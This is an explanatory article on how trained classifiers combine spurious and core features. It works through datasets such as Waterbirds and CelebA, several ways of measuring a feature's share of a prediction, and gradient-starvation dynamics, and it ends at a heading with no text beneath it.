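# Spurious and intended features side by side in trained classifiers

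## Core features, spurious features and the datasets used to study them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples marked with the correct class, called the label. For example, a network might be trained to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) and landbirds. Its makers want it to classify by the bird. But pelicans mostly appear in front of water and woodpeckers in front of trees, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, and the network usually learns to use both. Most of the time this does no harm, because the bird and the background indicate the same class. When they conflict, as in a photograph of a mallard in a bamboo forest, the output depends on how much weight the network learned to give each.

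The bird here is a *core feature*, a property of the input that the makers want the classifier to base its decision on. The background is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define it.

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in shows in Germany in the early 1900s. He got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see his questioner but only 2 of 35 when he could not, because he was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Researchers now use his name for classifiers that reach right answers from the wrong evidence, though a trained network usually has a mix of spurious and intended features, while Hans had only the spurious cue.

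### Waterbirds, and the vocabulary that goes with it

The bird example is a real dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* so that they could control how often bird and background matched. They cut birds out of an existing collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

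| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the training counts in this form, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same counts along with those for the test set. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) swaps the groups, assigning the 3,498 to waterbirds on water and the 56 to landbirds on water, as does *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025). The first version is correct, since Sagawa and colleagues, who originally described the dataset, report 4,795 training images and name waterbirds on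 land as the smallest group, with 56. The error matters a little because landbirds make up 77% of the training set, so both the background and the higher frequency of landbirds push a classifier towards labelling a waterbird on land as a landbird.

Each row of the table is a *group*, the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The two middle rows contain the *conflict examples*, in which bird and background point to different labels. *Correlation strength* is the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, here 4,555 of 4,795, or 95%. A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on the training images but get every conflict example wrong. Because average accuracy can be high despite such errors, researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. When Sagawa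 and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Using the background alone would have given about 0% on that group, so 60% is roughly what one would expect from a network that uses a mixture of bird and background.

"The ordinary way" is *standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

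$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct label. Every image has equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for about 1% of the terms, and no term distinguishes birds from backgrounds.

The network has two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is nearly all of the network, turns the image into a vector of numbers. The *last layer* computes weighted sums of those numbers to give each class a raw score, called a *logit*. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

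### What makes a feature spurious

Researchers agree more on examples of spurious features than on the definition. For Izmailov and colleagues, a feature is spurious if it predicts the label without being causally related to it. One can test this, at least in thought, by changing only that feature and checking whether the true label changes. On the other common definition, a feature is spurious if its correlation with the label holds in the training data but not where people will use the classifier. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls these two definitions "non-causal" and "non-robust". The background in Waterbirds images is spurious under both, because a mallard pasted onto a forest is still a mallard, and the correlation between background and label does not hold in the test set.

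Eisenstein illustrates the relation between the two definitions with invented restaurant reviews. Each review names a dish, pizza or sushi, and either praises it or complains. Praised pizza and criticised sushi each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the two opposite pairings have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. At $\alpha = 0$ the dish carries no information about the sentiment. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it agrees with the sentiment in 95% of reviews, the same figure as in Waterbirds. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment at any value of $\alpha$, so the dish can be informative without being a cause. It is easy to imagine diners who prefer sushi, which would make $\alpha$ negative, but much harder to imagine diners who use "delicious" as a complaint. Because frequencies shift between data sources while the meanings of words mostly stay the same, Eisenstein expects the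 two definitions to coincide fairly often.

A correlation that is spurious in the statistician's sense may still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and moonlight in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, so the correlation between them is spurious. It is also stable, and a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well.

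In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. People who write contradictions for these datasets often just negate the first sentence, so words like "not" and "never" predict the contradiction label, and the literature treats them as a standard spurious feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that these words can also be a cause of the label. If the first sentence describes a sum of money growing over time and the second is "The differential will not grow", deleting "not" removes the contradiction.

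To sort such cases they use two probabilities. Write $L(f, c)$ for the true label of an input that has the feature $f$ and otherwise consists of $c$, write $f'$ for something else standing in the place of $f$, and let $y$ be the label in question. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature:

$$PN = \Pr\big[L(f', c) \neq y \;\big|\; L(f, c) = y\big]$$

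The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature into an example with a different label would produce the label $y$:

$$PS = \Pr\big[L(f, c) = y \;\big|\; L(f', c) \neq y\big]$$

A director's name in a film review is low in both necessity and sufficiency for the label, and a good model should ignore it. Negation is high in necessity but low in sufficiency. A model that ignored negation would be broken, so the fault to look for is treating it as enough to determine the label. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - PS$ averaged over contexts, where $PS$ is the probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that, taken strictly, this may make every feature of language spurious to some degree. The definition is too broad, but the distinction between the two kinds of feature still holds.

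Bell and Wang classified 287 machine-learning papers by how they defined spuriousness. Only 12 relied on a causal definition, while 126 appealed to whether the correlation generalises and 104 to whether the feature is relevant to the task. Others invoked harm or what a human would go by, and one paper could count under several headings. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer intends and is rarely a property of the data itself. In one of their examples, an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, shows an angler holding the catch. Only the fish's pixels are relevant, because the list of classes includes "tench" but not "angler".

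Whether a bird's background is a spurious feature depends on what the classifier is for. The pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds are irrelevant by construction. In the wild, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a bird's characteristics cause both its label and its surroundings, so the surroundings are real evidence. It makes sense for an app that names birds for people out walking to use the lake, but not for a survey meant to find out which waterbirds have moved inland. *Spawrious* (2023) accepts that humans use context too, but objects to a feature that is enough by itself to trigger a class when the object is missing from the picture.

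In one collection of chest X-rays, most images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) also show a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. Izmailov and colleagues knew of no healthy patient in the data with a drain, so a model could use the drain as a shortcut without necessarily losing accuracy on other patients. They did not try to remove this shortcut, but wanted the model to also work on sick patients without a drain, who would presumably benefit most from a diagnosis.

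### CelebA, Dominoes and MultiNLI

Three other datasets are common. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond. The spurious feature is gender, as recorded in the dataset. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Women make up 94% of the blond class, but gender is a much stronger cue for men, since 98% of men and about three-quarters of women are not blond. If correlation strength is measured as the share of images that show a blond woman or a non-blond man, it is only about 55%, far below that of Waterbirds. That single number is therefore a poor guide to how badly a cue can mislead a classifier.

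CelebA also gives researchers less control than a pasted dataset. They cannot add blond men at will, and the test set has only 180, so a worst-group accuracy for that group is computed from few images. Hair length is another possible spurious feature, alongside gender. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, note that most of the blond people pictured are women with long hair, so hair length also predicts the label.

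Dominoes is an entirely artificial dataset in which each image stacks one small picture on top of another. In the version that Kirichenko and colleagues used, the top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half is, depending on the variant, a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half is the core feature and always matches the label. The digit on top is the spurious feature and matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. At 100%, the two halves predict the label equally well, so only the experimenters' decision makes the bottom half the intended evidence. Experimenters can use the dataset to pair a simple feature with a harder one and control the correlation between them.

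MultiNLI is the text dataset, made up of sentence pairs for the inference task described above. Sagawa and colleagues marked each pair by whether its second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which gives six groups:

| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment (the second sentence follows) | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

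When one of these negation words is present, the label is "contradiction" 76% of the time. But the words occur in only 7% of the pairs, and 84% of contradictions contain none of them, so a classifier cannot perform well using negation alone. In a typical conflict example, the first sentence says that someone realised a lawyer did not know, and the second, "he realised that the lawyer had no idea", contains "no" but still follows from the first.

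### Encoded, used and decisive

Saying that a network "has learned the background" could mean any of three things. The background is *encoded* if one can read it from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute. It is *used* if changing it changes the output, and it is *decisive* for a particular image if changing it changes the predicted class.

The Dominoes experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues show that a network can encode the core feature even when its predictions rely on a spurious one. The top half of each image contained a digit, the spurious feature, and the bottom half contained the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it and scored 0% on the worst group. The team then kept the feature extractor and fitted a new linear classifier to its output, using images in which the top digit no longer predicted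 the label. When the bottom half showed handwritten digits or clothing, the new classifier recovered the core feature with high accuracy.

A classifier can also use a feature without that feature deciding the prediction. In an invented example, a network's score is its waterbird logit minus its landbird logit, so it predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. A waterbird adds 2 to the score and a landbird subtracts 2, while a water background adds 3 and a land background subtracts 3. A mallard in a forest then scores −1 and a sparrow in a forest scores −5. Changing the bird moves the score by 4, but the network predicts "landbird" both times. A mallard on a lake scores +5, so changing the background does change the prediction. The predicted class follows the background in all four combinations of bird and background, and anyone who saw only the predictions would conclude that this network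 ignores birds.

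## What it means for a feature to have a share of a prediction

A feature's *share* is its contribution to a prediction as a fraction of the total, for example 60% background and 40% bird. Several reasonable methods exist for calculating it, and they can give very different numbers for the same network. The invented bird classifier above is simple enough that one can apply each method by hand.

Let $c$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $s$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The network's score is

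$$z = 2c + 3s$$

With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on this difference between their logits, which people usually call the logit too. The probability of "waterbird" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the two classes are equally common, $c$ always equals the label, and $s$ agrees with the label in 95% of photographs, as in Waterbirds.

### Shares of decisions and shares of the logit

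The prediction always follows the background, so the network is right on 95% of photographs and wrong on every conflict example. Blanking out the background sets $s = 0$, so the score becomes $2c$ and accuracy rises to 100%.

One can define the spurious share as the fraction of conflict examples in which the background determines the decision, or as the background's fraction of the combined size of the two terms in the logit. For $z = 2c + 3s$, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. The figures differ because the larger term determines the decision even when it is only slightly larger. With $z = 2.99c + 3s$, the background would still determine every conflict decision while supplying barely half of the logit. With the weights swapped, at $z = 3c + 2s$, its share of decisions would drop to 0% but its share of the logit only to 40%.

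Real photographs vary more. A clear pelican might add 4 to the score and a distant duck only 1, so the bird outweighs a conflicting background in some images but not in others. In Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, 40% of the predictions for waterbirds on land matched the background.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, build a conflict measure from pairs of inputs that match in the core feature and differ in the spurious one, and pairs that do the reverse. For each set of pairs, they take how often the network gives both inputs the same class and subtract how often both have the same label. The "shortcut bias" is half the difference between the two results. The network $2c + 3s$ always assigns different classes to matching birds on different backgrounds (a result of −1) and the same class to different birds on matching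 backgrounds (+1), so its bias is 1, the maximum. The bias of $3c + 2s$ would be 0, so in this example the measure is all-or-nothing, like a count of conflict decisions.

With more than two classes, a share of decisions can also hide how well the network recognises either feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make this objection to the shape-bias score, which researchers compute from images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. A network that names the shape's class on 8% of images and the texture's class on 2% gets the same score as one that does so on 80% and 20%. The share also depends on which answers the experimenters allow. If a network's top three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and they allow only "cat" and "dog", they record a decision for "cat" that the network did not make. And if the texture in an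 image is vivid and the shape faint, the share partly reflects the image rather than the network.

The logit share also depends on an unstated choice of comparison input. The contributions of 2 from the bird and 3 from the background are relative to an image with neither. Compared with a sparrow in a forest, a mallard on a lake scores 10 higher, 4 from the bird and 6 from the background, so the background's share is still 60%. Compared with a sparrow on the same lake, it scores 4 higher, all from the bird.

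Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar example with the function $x_1x_2$ at the point where both inputs equal 1. They use Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a function's slope along the line from a reference point to the input. Each input gets a credit of 1/2 when the reference is (0, 0), but $x_2$ gets all the credit when it is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for the reference used, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every method for dividing a prediction among features depends on assumptions of this kind. Methods disagree widely in practice. Krishna and colleagues, whom Sarpong and Commey cite, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

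### Shares of the variance

So far the logit share describes single photographs. To describe a whole dataset, one can ask how much of the variation in the score goes with each term. The variance share of the spurious feature is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(3s, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \frac{9 + 6\rho}{13 + 12\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $c$ and $s$. At 95% agreement $\rho$ is 0.9. When bird and background are independent it is 0, and when they agree in only 5% of photographs it is −0.9.

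| Agreement between bird and background | Cov(3s, z) | Var(z) | Spurious share | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data) | 14.4 | 23.8 | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| 50% (independent) | 9 | 13 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 5% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 164% | −64% |

The network is the same in all three rows. In the last row, the bird and background terms nearly always have opposite signs, so most scores are +1 or −1 and the variance is small. The background term alone would have a variance of 9, but the bird term cancels most of it, so the core share is negative. The network still uses the bird, since a waterbird still adds 2 to the score. A different variance share on a new dataset is therefore not evidence that the network has changed.

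Hoffman suggested this measure for linear regression in 1960 and Pratt defended it in 1987, according to *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010). The paper adds that most authors discourage its use, and it lists two defects, one of which is that the measure can be negative.

Crediting each feature with everything one can predict from it does not solve the problem. This approach comes from the study of how a model's inputs affect its output, and Hart and Gremaud (2018) discuss it in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*. In the training data of the bird example, photographs with water have an average score of 4.8 and photographs of waterbirds 4.7, which gives the background a share of 97% and the bird a share of 93%. To bring the total back to 100%, the method assigns −90% to an interaction between the two,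 although the formula for $z$ contains no interaction. Hart and Gremaud show the same effect for the sum of two correlated variables and conclude that the numbers no longer make sense as contributions to the variance.

### How redundancy hides reliance

Many experiments estimate reliance by removing one feature and measuring how much the output changes. For a mallard on a lake, where $c = s = +1$, the network gives these probabilities of "waterbird":

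| Evidence in the image | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 5 | 0.993 |
| Bird only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Background only | 3 | 0.953 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing the bird lowers the prediction by only 0.041, and removing the background lowers it by only 0.113. Removing both lowers it by 0.493, more than three times the sum of the separate drops, so either small drop alone understates how much the network uses that feature. The two features are *redundant*, meaning that each can largely make up for the absence of the other. If one nevertheless converts the separate drops into shares, the background gets 73% and the bird 27%.

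The classifier's hidden reliance on the background appears when the features conflict. For a mallard in a forest, blanking out the background raises the probability of "waterbird" by 0.612, from 0.269 to 0.881. This is more than five times the effect when the mallard is on the lake. Averaging over ordinary test images, 95% of which have no conflict, would give an average effect of about 0.14.

This redundancy disappears on the logit scale, where removing the bird always changes $z$ by 2 and removing the background always changes it by 3. It comes from the curve that turns logits into probabilities, which flattens near 1. The size of a removal effect therefore depends on whether we measure logits or probabilities.

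Redundancy can also occur deeper in a network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers two components whose outputs meet in an OR gate, so that either one is enough. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, so an experiment that removes one at a time would miss both. Restoring either one after corrupting both brings back the correct output. With an AND gate, which needs both components, corrupting either one breaks the output, and restoring only one after corrupting both does not repair it. Removing a feature from a complete input can therefore give a different result from adding it to an empty one.

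Shapley values combine the two. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Write $v$ for the output when only the listed features are present. With two features, the Shapley value of the spurious one is

$$\phi_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(s) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(c,s) - v(c)\big]$$

The background's value is the average of what it adds to an empty image and what it adds to an image that already contains the bird. For the mallard on the lake, the background adds 0.453 and 0.113, which average to 0.283. The bird adds 0.381 and 0.041, which average to 0.211. The two values add up to the total gain of 0.493, apart from rounding, and the background's share is 57%.

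With more features, researchers average each feature's gain over every order in which the features could be added. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes the output gets none, and the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their values. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because $d$ features have $2^d$ combinations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, researchers sample some of the orders.

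*ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends AI models for a given task. Its inputs include a model's name and a written description of the model. Each of these two inputs helps considerably when the other is absent but adds much less when the other is present. Removing one input at a time obscured this overlap, while Shapley values revealed it.

Shapley values lose some information. Each input gets 1/2 in both an OR gate and an AND gate, even though a single input is enough for OR while AND needs both. With only two features, it is better to report all four outputs, as in the table above, because they show which case applies.

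### Redundancy in the data

The 95% agreement between bird and background is a separate kind of redundancy that comes from the photographs. It affects any measure that lets one feature predict the other. Hart and Gremaud recommend a "total" index, the fraction of the variance in the score that cannot be recovered without a given feature. In the training data, this index is 7% for the background, 3% for the bird, and 100% for the two together. The individual values are low because each feature predicts the other well.

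Some methods measure the data alone. In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) split the information that core and spurious features carry about the label into four parts: what only the core feature provides, what only the spurious feature provides, what both provide, and what is available only when the two are combined. They propose the part unique to the spurious feature as a measure of how spurious a dataset is.

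In the bird example, the label contains 1 bit. The background supplies 0.71 bits of it, but the bird supplies all of it, so the background has no unique information and the measure is 0. A network trained on this data could ignore the background without losing accuracy, yet $2c + 3s$ fits the same data and gets 60% of its logit from the background. A value of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore the feature. On Waterbirds, Halder and colleagues estimated that the background holds more unique information than the birds hold in total, but they first reduced each part of the image to a simple discrete code, which may have discarded details of the birds.

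Retraining raises the same issue. In linear regression, people have long used Shapley values to divide $R^2$, the fraction of variance that a regression explains, among features by fitting a new regression to each subset of them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites work on this from 1987 and 2001. In the bird example, a regression predicting the label has an $R^2$ of 1 with the bird alone, 0.81 with the background alone, and 1 with both. The background's Shapley share is 40.5%, but the regression fitted to both features gives the background a weight of 0 because the bird already predicts the label perfectly.

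### What counts as an absent feature

Blanking out the background meant setting $s = 0$, a value that no training photograph has. The accuracy of 100% depends on the assumption that the network treats a blank background as neutral. If it treated a grey background as land, every waterbird would score −1 and accuracy would be 50%.

Blanking out part of an input can itself change a real network's prediction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A removal experiment would make those parts look like evidence for the tumour when they are not. This distortion is usually called missingness bias. Researchers measure it by comparing how often the network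 predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with random parts missing. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by adding a linear correction to the network's logits, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. This fitting may also shrink some real effects of removal.

Some networks need no filler for the removed parts of an image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, 196 in a common version, and can process the image with patches left out. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop one patch at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the box around the object by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 indicates that the network relies more on the surroundings than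 on the object.

As a check, Kang and colleagues added noise to the whole object or to everything else and computed a similar ratio. They tested both methods on 4,375 ImageNet photographs with three differently trained networks. The methods disagreed about whether the ratio was above or below 1 for 20.5% to 40.5% of the photographs, depending on the network. They suggest that the noise may create artifacts and that the object outlines may be imperfect. Redundancy is another possible reason, since a lake covers many patches and removing one leaves the others. Dropping one patch from a complete image measures only what the patch adds when it is added last, and that case has a weight of just 1/196 in the patch's Shapley value.

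Another option is to fill in the missing feature with values from the data. The *marginal* version draws them from the whole dataset, whatever else is in the image. The *conditional* version draws them from images that match in the features still present. In the example, the marginal version gives the same logit contributions as blanking, 2 for the bird and 3 for the background. Under the conditional version, the average score is 4.7 given only a waterbird and 4.8 given only a water background, so the Shapley values are 2.45 and 2.55. Even for a network that ignored birds, with $z = 3s$, the conditional version would credit the bird with 1.35 of the 3 points.

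*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the difference in general terms. Conditional values spread credit between correlated features, while marginal values describe the function the model computes. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists further variants, which exist because Shapley's uniqueness proof applies only once someone has chosen $v$. Marginal values are usually better for studying spurious features, because the aim is to find out what the network uses. Computing them produces unusual combinations of features, such as mallards in forests, but those are the cases where relying on the background causes errors.

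### The Core Effect Percentage

Swapping a feature for another real one avoids blanks altogether. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, define a measure on this basis. They replace the core part of an input with the core part of another example, leave the rest unchanged, and call the absolute change in the output $E_{\text{core}}$. They do the same with the spurious part to get $E_{\text{spu}}$. The Core Effect Percentage is the average over inputs of the core effect's fraction of the two:

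$$\mathrm{CEP} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x) + E_{\text{spu}}(x)}\right] \times 100\%$$

A value near 100% means the output depends almost entirely on the core feature, and a value near 0% means it depends almost entirely on the spurious one. In the bird example, switching to a bird of the other class changes the logit by 4, and switching to the other kind of background changes it by 6, so the CEP is 40%. It is 40% for every combination of bird and background, so unlike the variance share, it doesn't depend on how correlated the two are.

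The result still depends on some choices. If the output is the probability, the CEP falls to 27%. The choice of replacements also matters, because swapping a mallard for another waterbird leaves $c$ unchanged. Drawing each replacement at random from balanced data and skipping the cases where neither feature changes raises the average to 47%. Because the CEP averages ratios, an input whose output barely moves counts as much as one whose output changes completely.

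Swapping also requires separating the features. This is easy in Dominoes, where Chew and Wang found that standard training produces a mixture, but much harder for gender and hair colour in a portrait.

The table lists each measure's value for the bird example. The removal and Shapley values refer to the probability for a mallard on a lake.

| Measure | Spurious share | Question | What it needs | When it misleads |
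|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict share | 100% | Which feature wins when they disagree? | Conflict examples and the predicted classes | One feature wins narrowly every time, or the network often picks a third class |
| Logit share | 60% | How large is each feature's term in the score? | A score with a separate term for each feature, and a reference input | The features interact, or readers assume a different reference |
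| Variance share | 60.5% in training, 69.2% if independent, 164% at 5% agreement | How much of the variation in the score goes with each term? | Separate terms and a dataset | The correlation differs between datasets, or the features pull in opposite directions |
| Removal share | 73% | How much does the output change without the feature? | A way to remove one feature | The features are redundant, or the network reacts to the blank |
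| Shapley share | 57% | How much does the feature add, averaged over all orders? | The output for every combination of features, and a rule for absent ones | The rule gives credit to unused features, or readers need to tell OR from AND |
| 100% minus the CEP | 60% on the logit, 73% on the probability | How much does the output change when another example's feature takes its place? | Features that one can swap separately | The replacement resembles the original, or the features overlap in the image |

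## Why training picks up both kinds of feature

Standard training picks up any feature that lowers the average loss, and in the bird photographs both the bird and the background do. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, with larger changes where the loss falls more steeply. The bird example has only two features and two weights, so one can follow these changes by hand.

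### Gradient starvation in the bird example

Write the score as $z = w_c c + w_s s$, with both weights starting at 0. As before, the bird always matches the label, and $p$ is the correlation strength. The average logistic loss, the standard penalty for two classes, is

$$L = p\log\big(1+e^{-(w_c+w_s)}\big) + (1-p)\log\big(1+e^{-(w_c-w_s)}\big)$$

Let $e_m = 1/(1+e^{w_c+w_s})$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class when bird and background match, and let $e_x = 1/(1+e^{w_c-w_s})$ be the same probability for a conflict example. Each step changes the two weights in proportion to

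$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = p\,e_m + (1-p)\,e_x \qquad\quad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = p\,e_m - (1-p)\,e_x$$

Every photograph raises the bird weight. Matching photographs also raise the background weight, while conflict examples lower it. A photograph that the network already classifies correctly with confidence barely changes either weight, because its error probability is close to 0.

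At the start of training, both error probabilities are 1/2. With $p = 0.95$, the push on the bird weight is 0.5 and the push on the background weight is 0.45, so the network begins to learn both features.

Now suppose the network learns the background much faster. While the bird weight is still near 0, the background weight settles at $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2.94$, where its upward and downward pushes cancel. The network then gives the wrong label a probability of 0.05 on matching photographs and 0.95 on conflict examples. The push on the bird weight has dropped to $2p(1-p) = 0.095$, which is 19% of its starting value. In general, the fraction left is $4p(1-p)$, which is about 4% when the background is right 99% of the time and zero when it is always right. Half of the remaining push comes from the conflict examples, although they are only one photograph in twenty.

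*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the same settling point and factor for a two-layer network in which one part has already fitted the spurious feature and the rest is still close to zero.

The push on the bird weight never stops completely, so that weight keeps growing. The table assumes that the background weight adjusts quickly enough to always be at the best value for the current bird weight. The last column compares the push on the bird weight with what it would be if the background carried no information.

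| Bird weight | Best background weight | Background's share of the logit | Relative push on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 100% | 19% |
| 1 | 2.17 | 68% | 28% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 47% | 37% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 34% | 41% |
| 5 | 1.49 | 23% | 43% |

Once the bird weight passes about 1.8, it exceeds the background weight, and the network gets every conflict example right. The best background weight for a bird weight of 2 is 1.75, so the network $2c + 3s$ from the previous section would still change if training continued. The background weight eventually levels off at half of $\log 19$, or 1.47, because the background still makes the network slightly more confident on 95% of the photographs. (Minimising the loss formula given by Qiu and colleagues also gives 1.47, although they write that the weight goes to 0 in the limit.) The background's share of the logit keeps falling, but slowly, because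 the bird weight grows only with the logarithm of the training time.

Once a network has learned one feature, training pushes it less to learn another, an effect called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They split the network's output on the training set into separate directions, called features, and give each a strength. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that when two features overlap slightly in the examples that carry them, the stronger one starves the weaker. The proof applies to very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights, trained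 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

The paper also gives a small demonstration with two crescent-shaped classes of points. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation made no difference.

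### Predictivity and availability

The calculation assumed that the network learns the background faster than the bird, even though the background matches the label less often. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

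Researchers tested how a feature's availability and predictiveness affect a network's reliance on it, using artificial data with two hidden features, each spread over 100 input numbers. The core feature was right 90% of the time. They made the other feature, the shortcut, more available by multiplying its signal, and varied how often it was right. Since both features were noisy, even the best possible classifier would use both to some extent, so they defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. Networks preferred the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and preferred a less predictive shortcut when its signal was strong enough. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's signal, the bias also grew with the depth of the network.

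Something similar happened in an image experiment where the colours of a circle and a square were the two features. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the colour of the larger shape. This may partly explain why backgrounds are such effective shortcuts, since they usually cover more pixels than the object. On Waterbirds images, Hermann and colleagues raised accuracy in classifying the bird on conflict examples by shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking out its colour.

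Availability also determines which feature the network learns first. In the bird example, making the background signal $k$ times as large makes its term in the score grow $k^2$ times as fast. The background's term then leads from the start if $k^2(2p-1) > 1$. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a condition of the same form for very wide networks: the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by $2p-1$, must exceed the core feature's strength. The spurious feature must therefore be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at 95% agreement, and more than twice as strong at 75%.

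Fazla and Hashemi also followed a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they recorded its average logits for landbirds on land, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The background logits levelled off much earlier than the bird logits. The cut-out images are unlike anything in the training set, so the sizes of the logits are less reliable than the order in which they levelled off. Li and colleagues saw the same order on coloured handwritten digits, where the network learned the colour quickly and the digit later.

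What makes a feature easy to learn is less settled. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of the classes, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complicated statistics. Other work finds that networks learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. But *Position* also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns in real data happen to be simple.

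### The claim that networks ignore the harder feature

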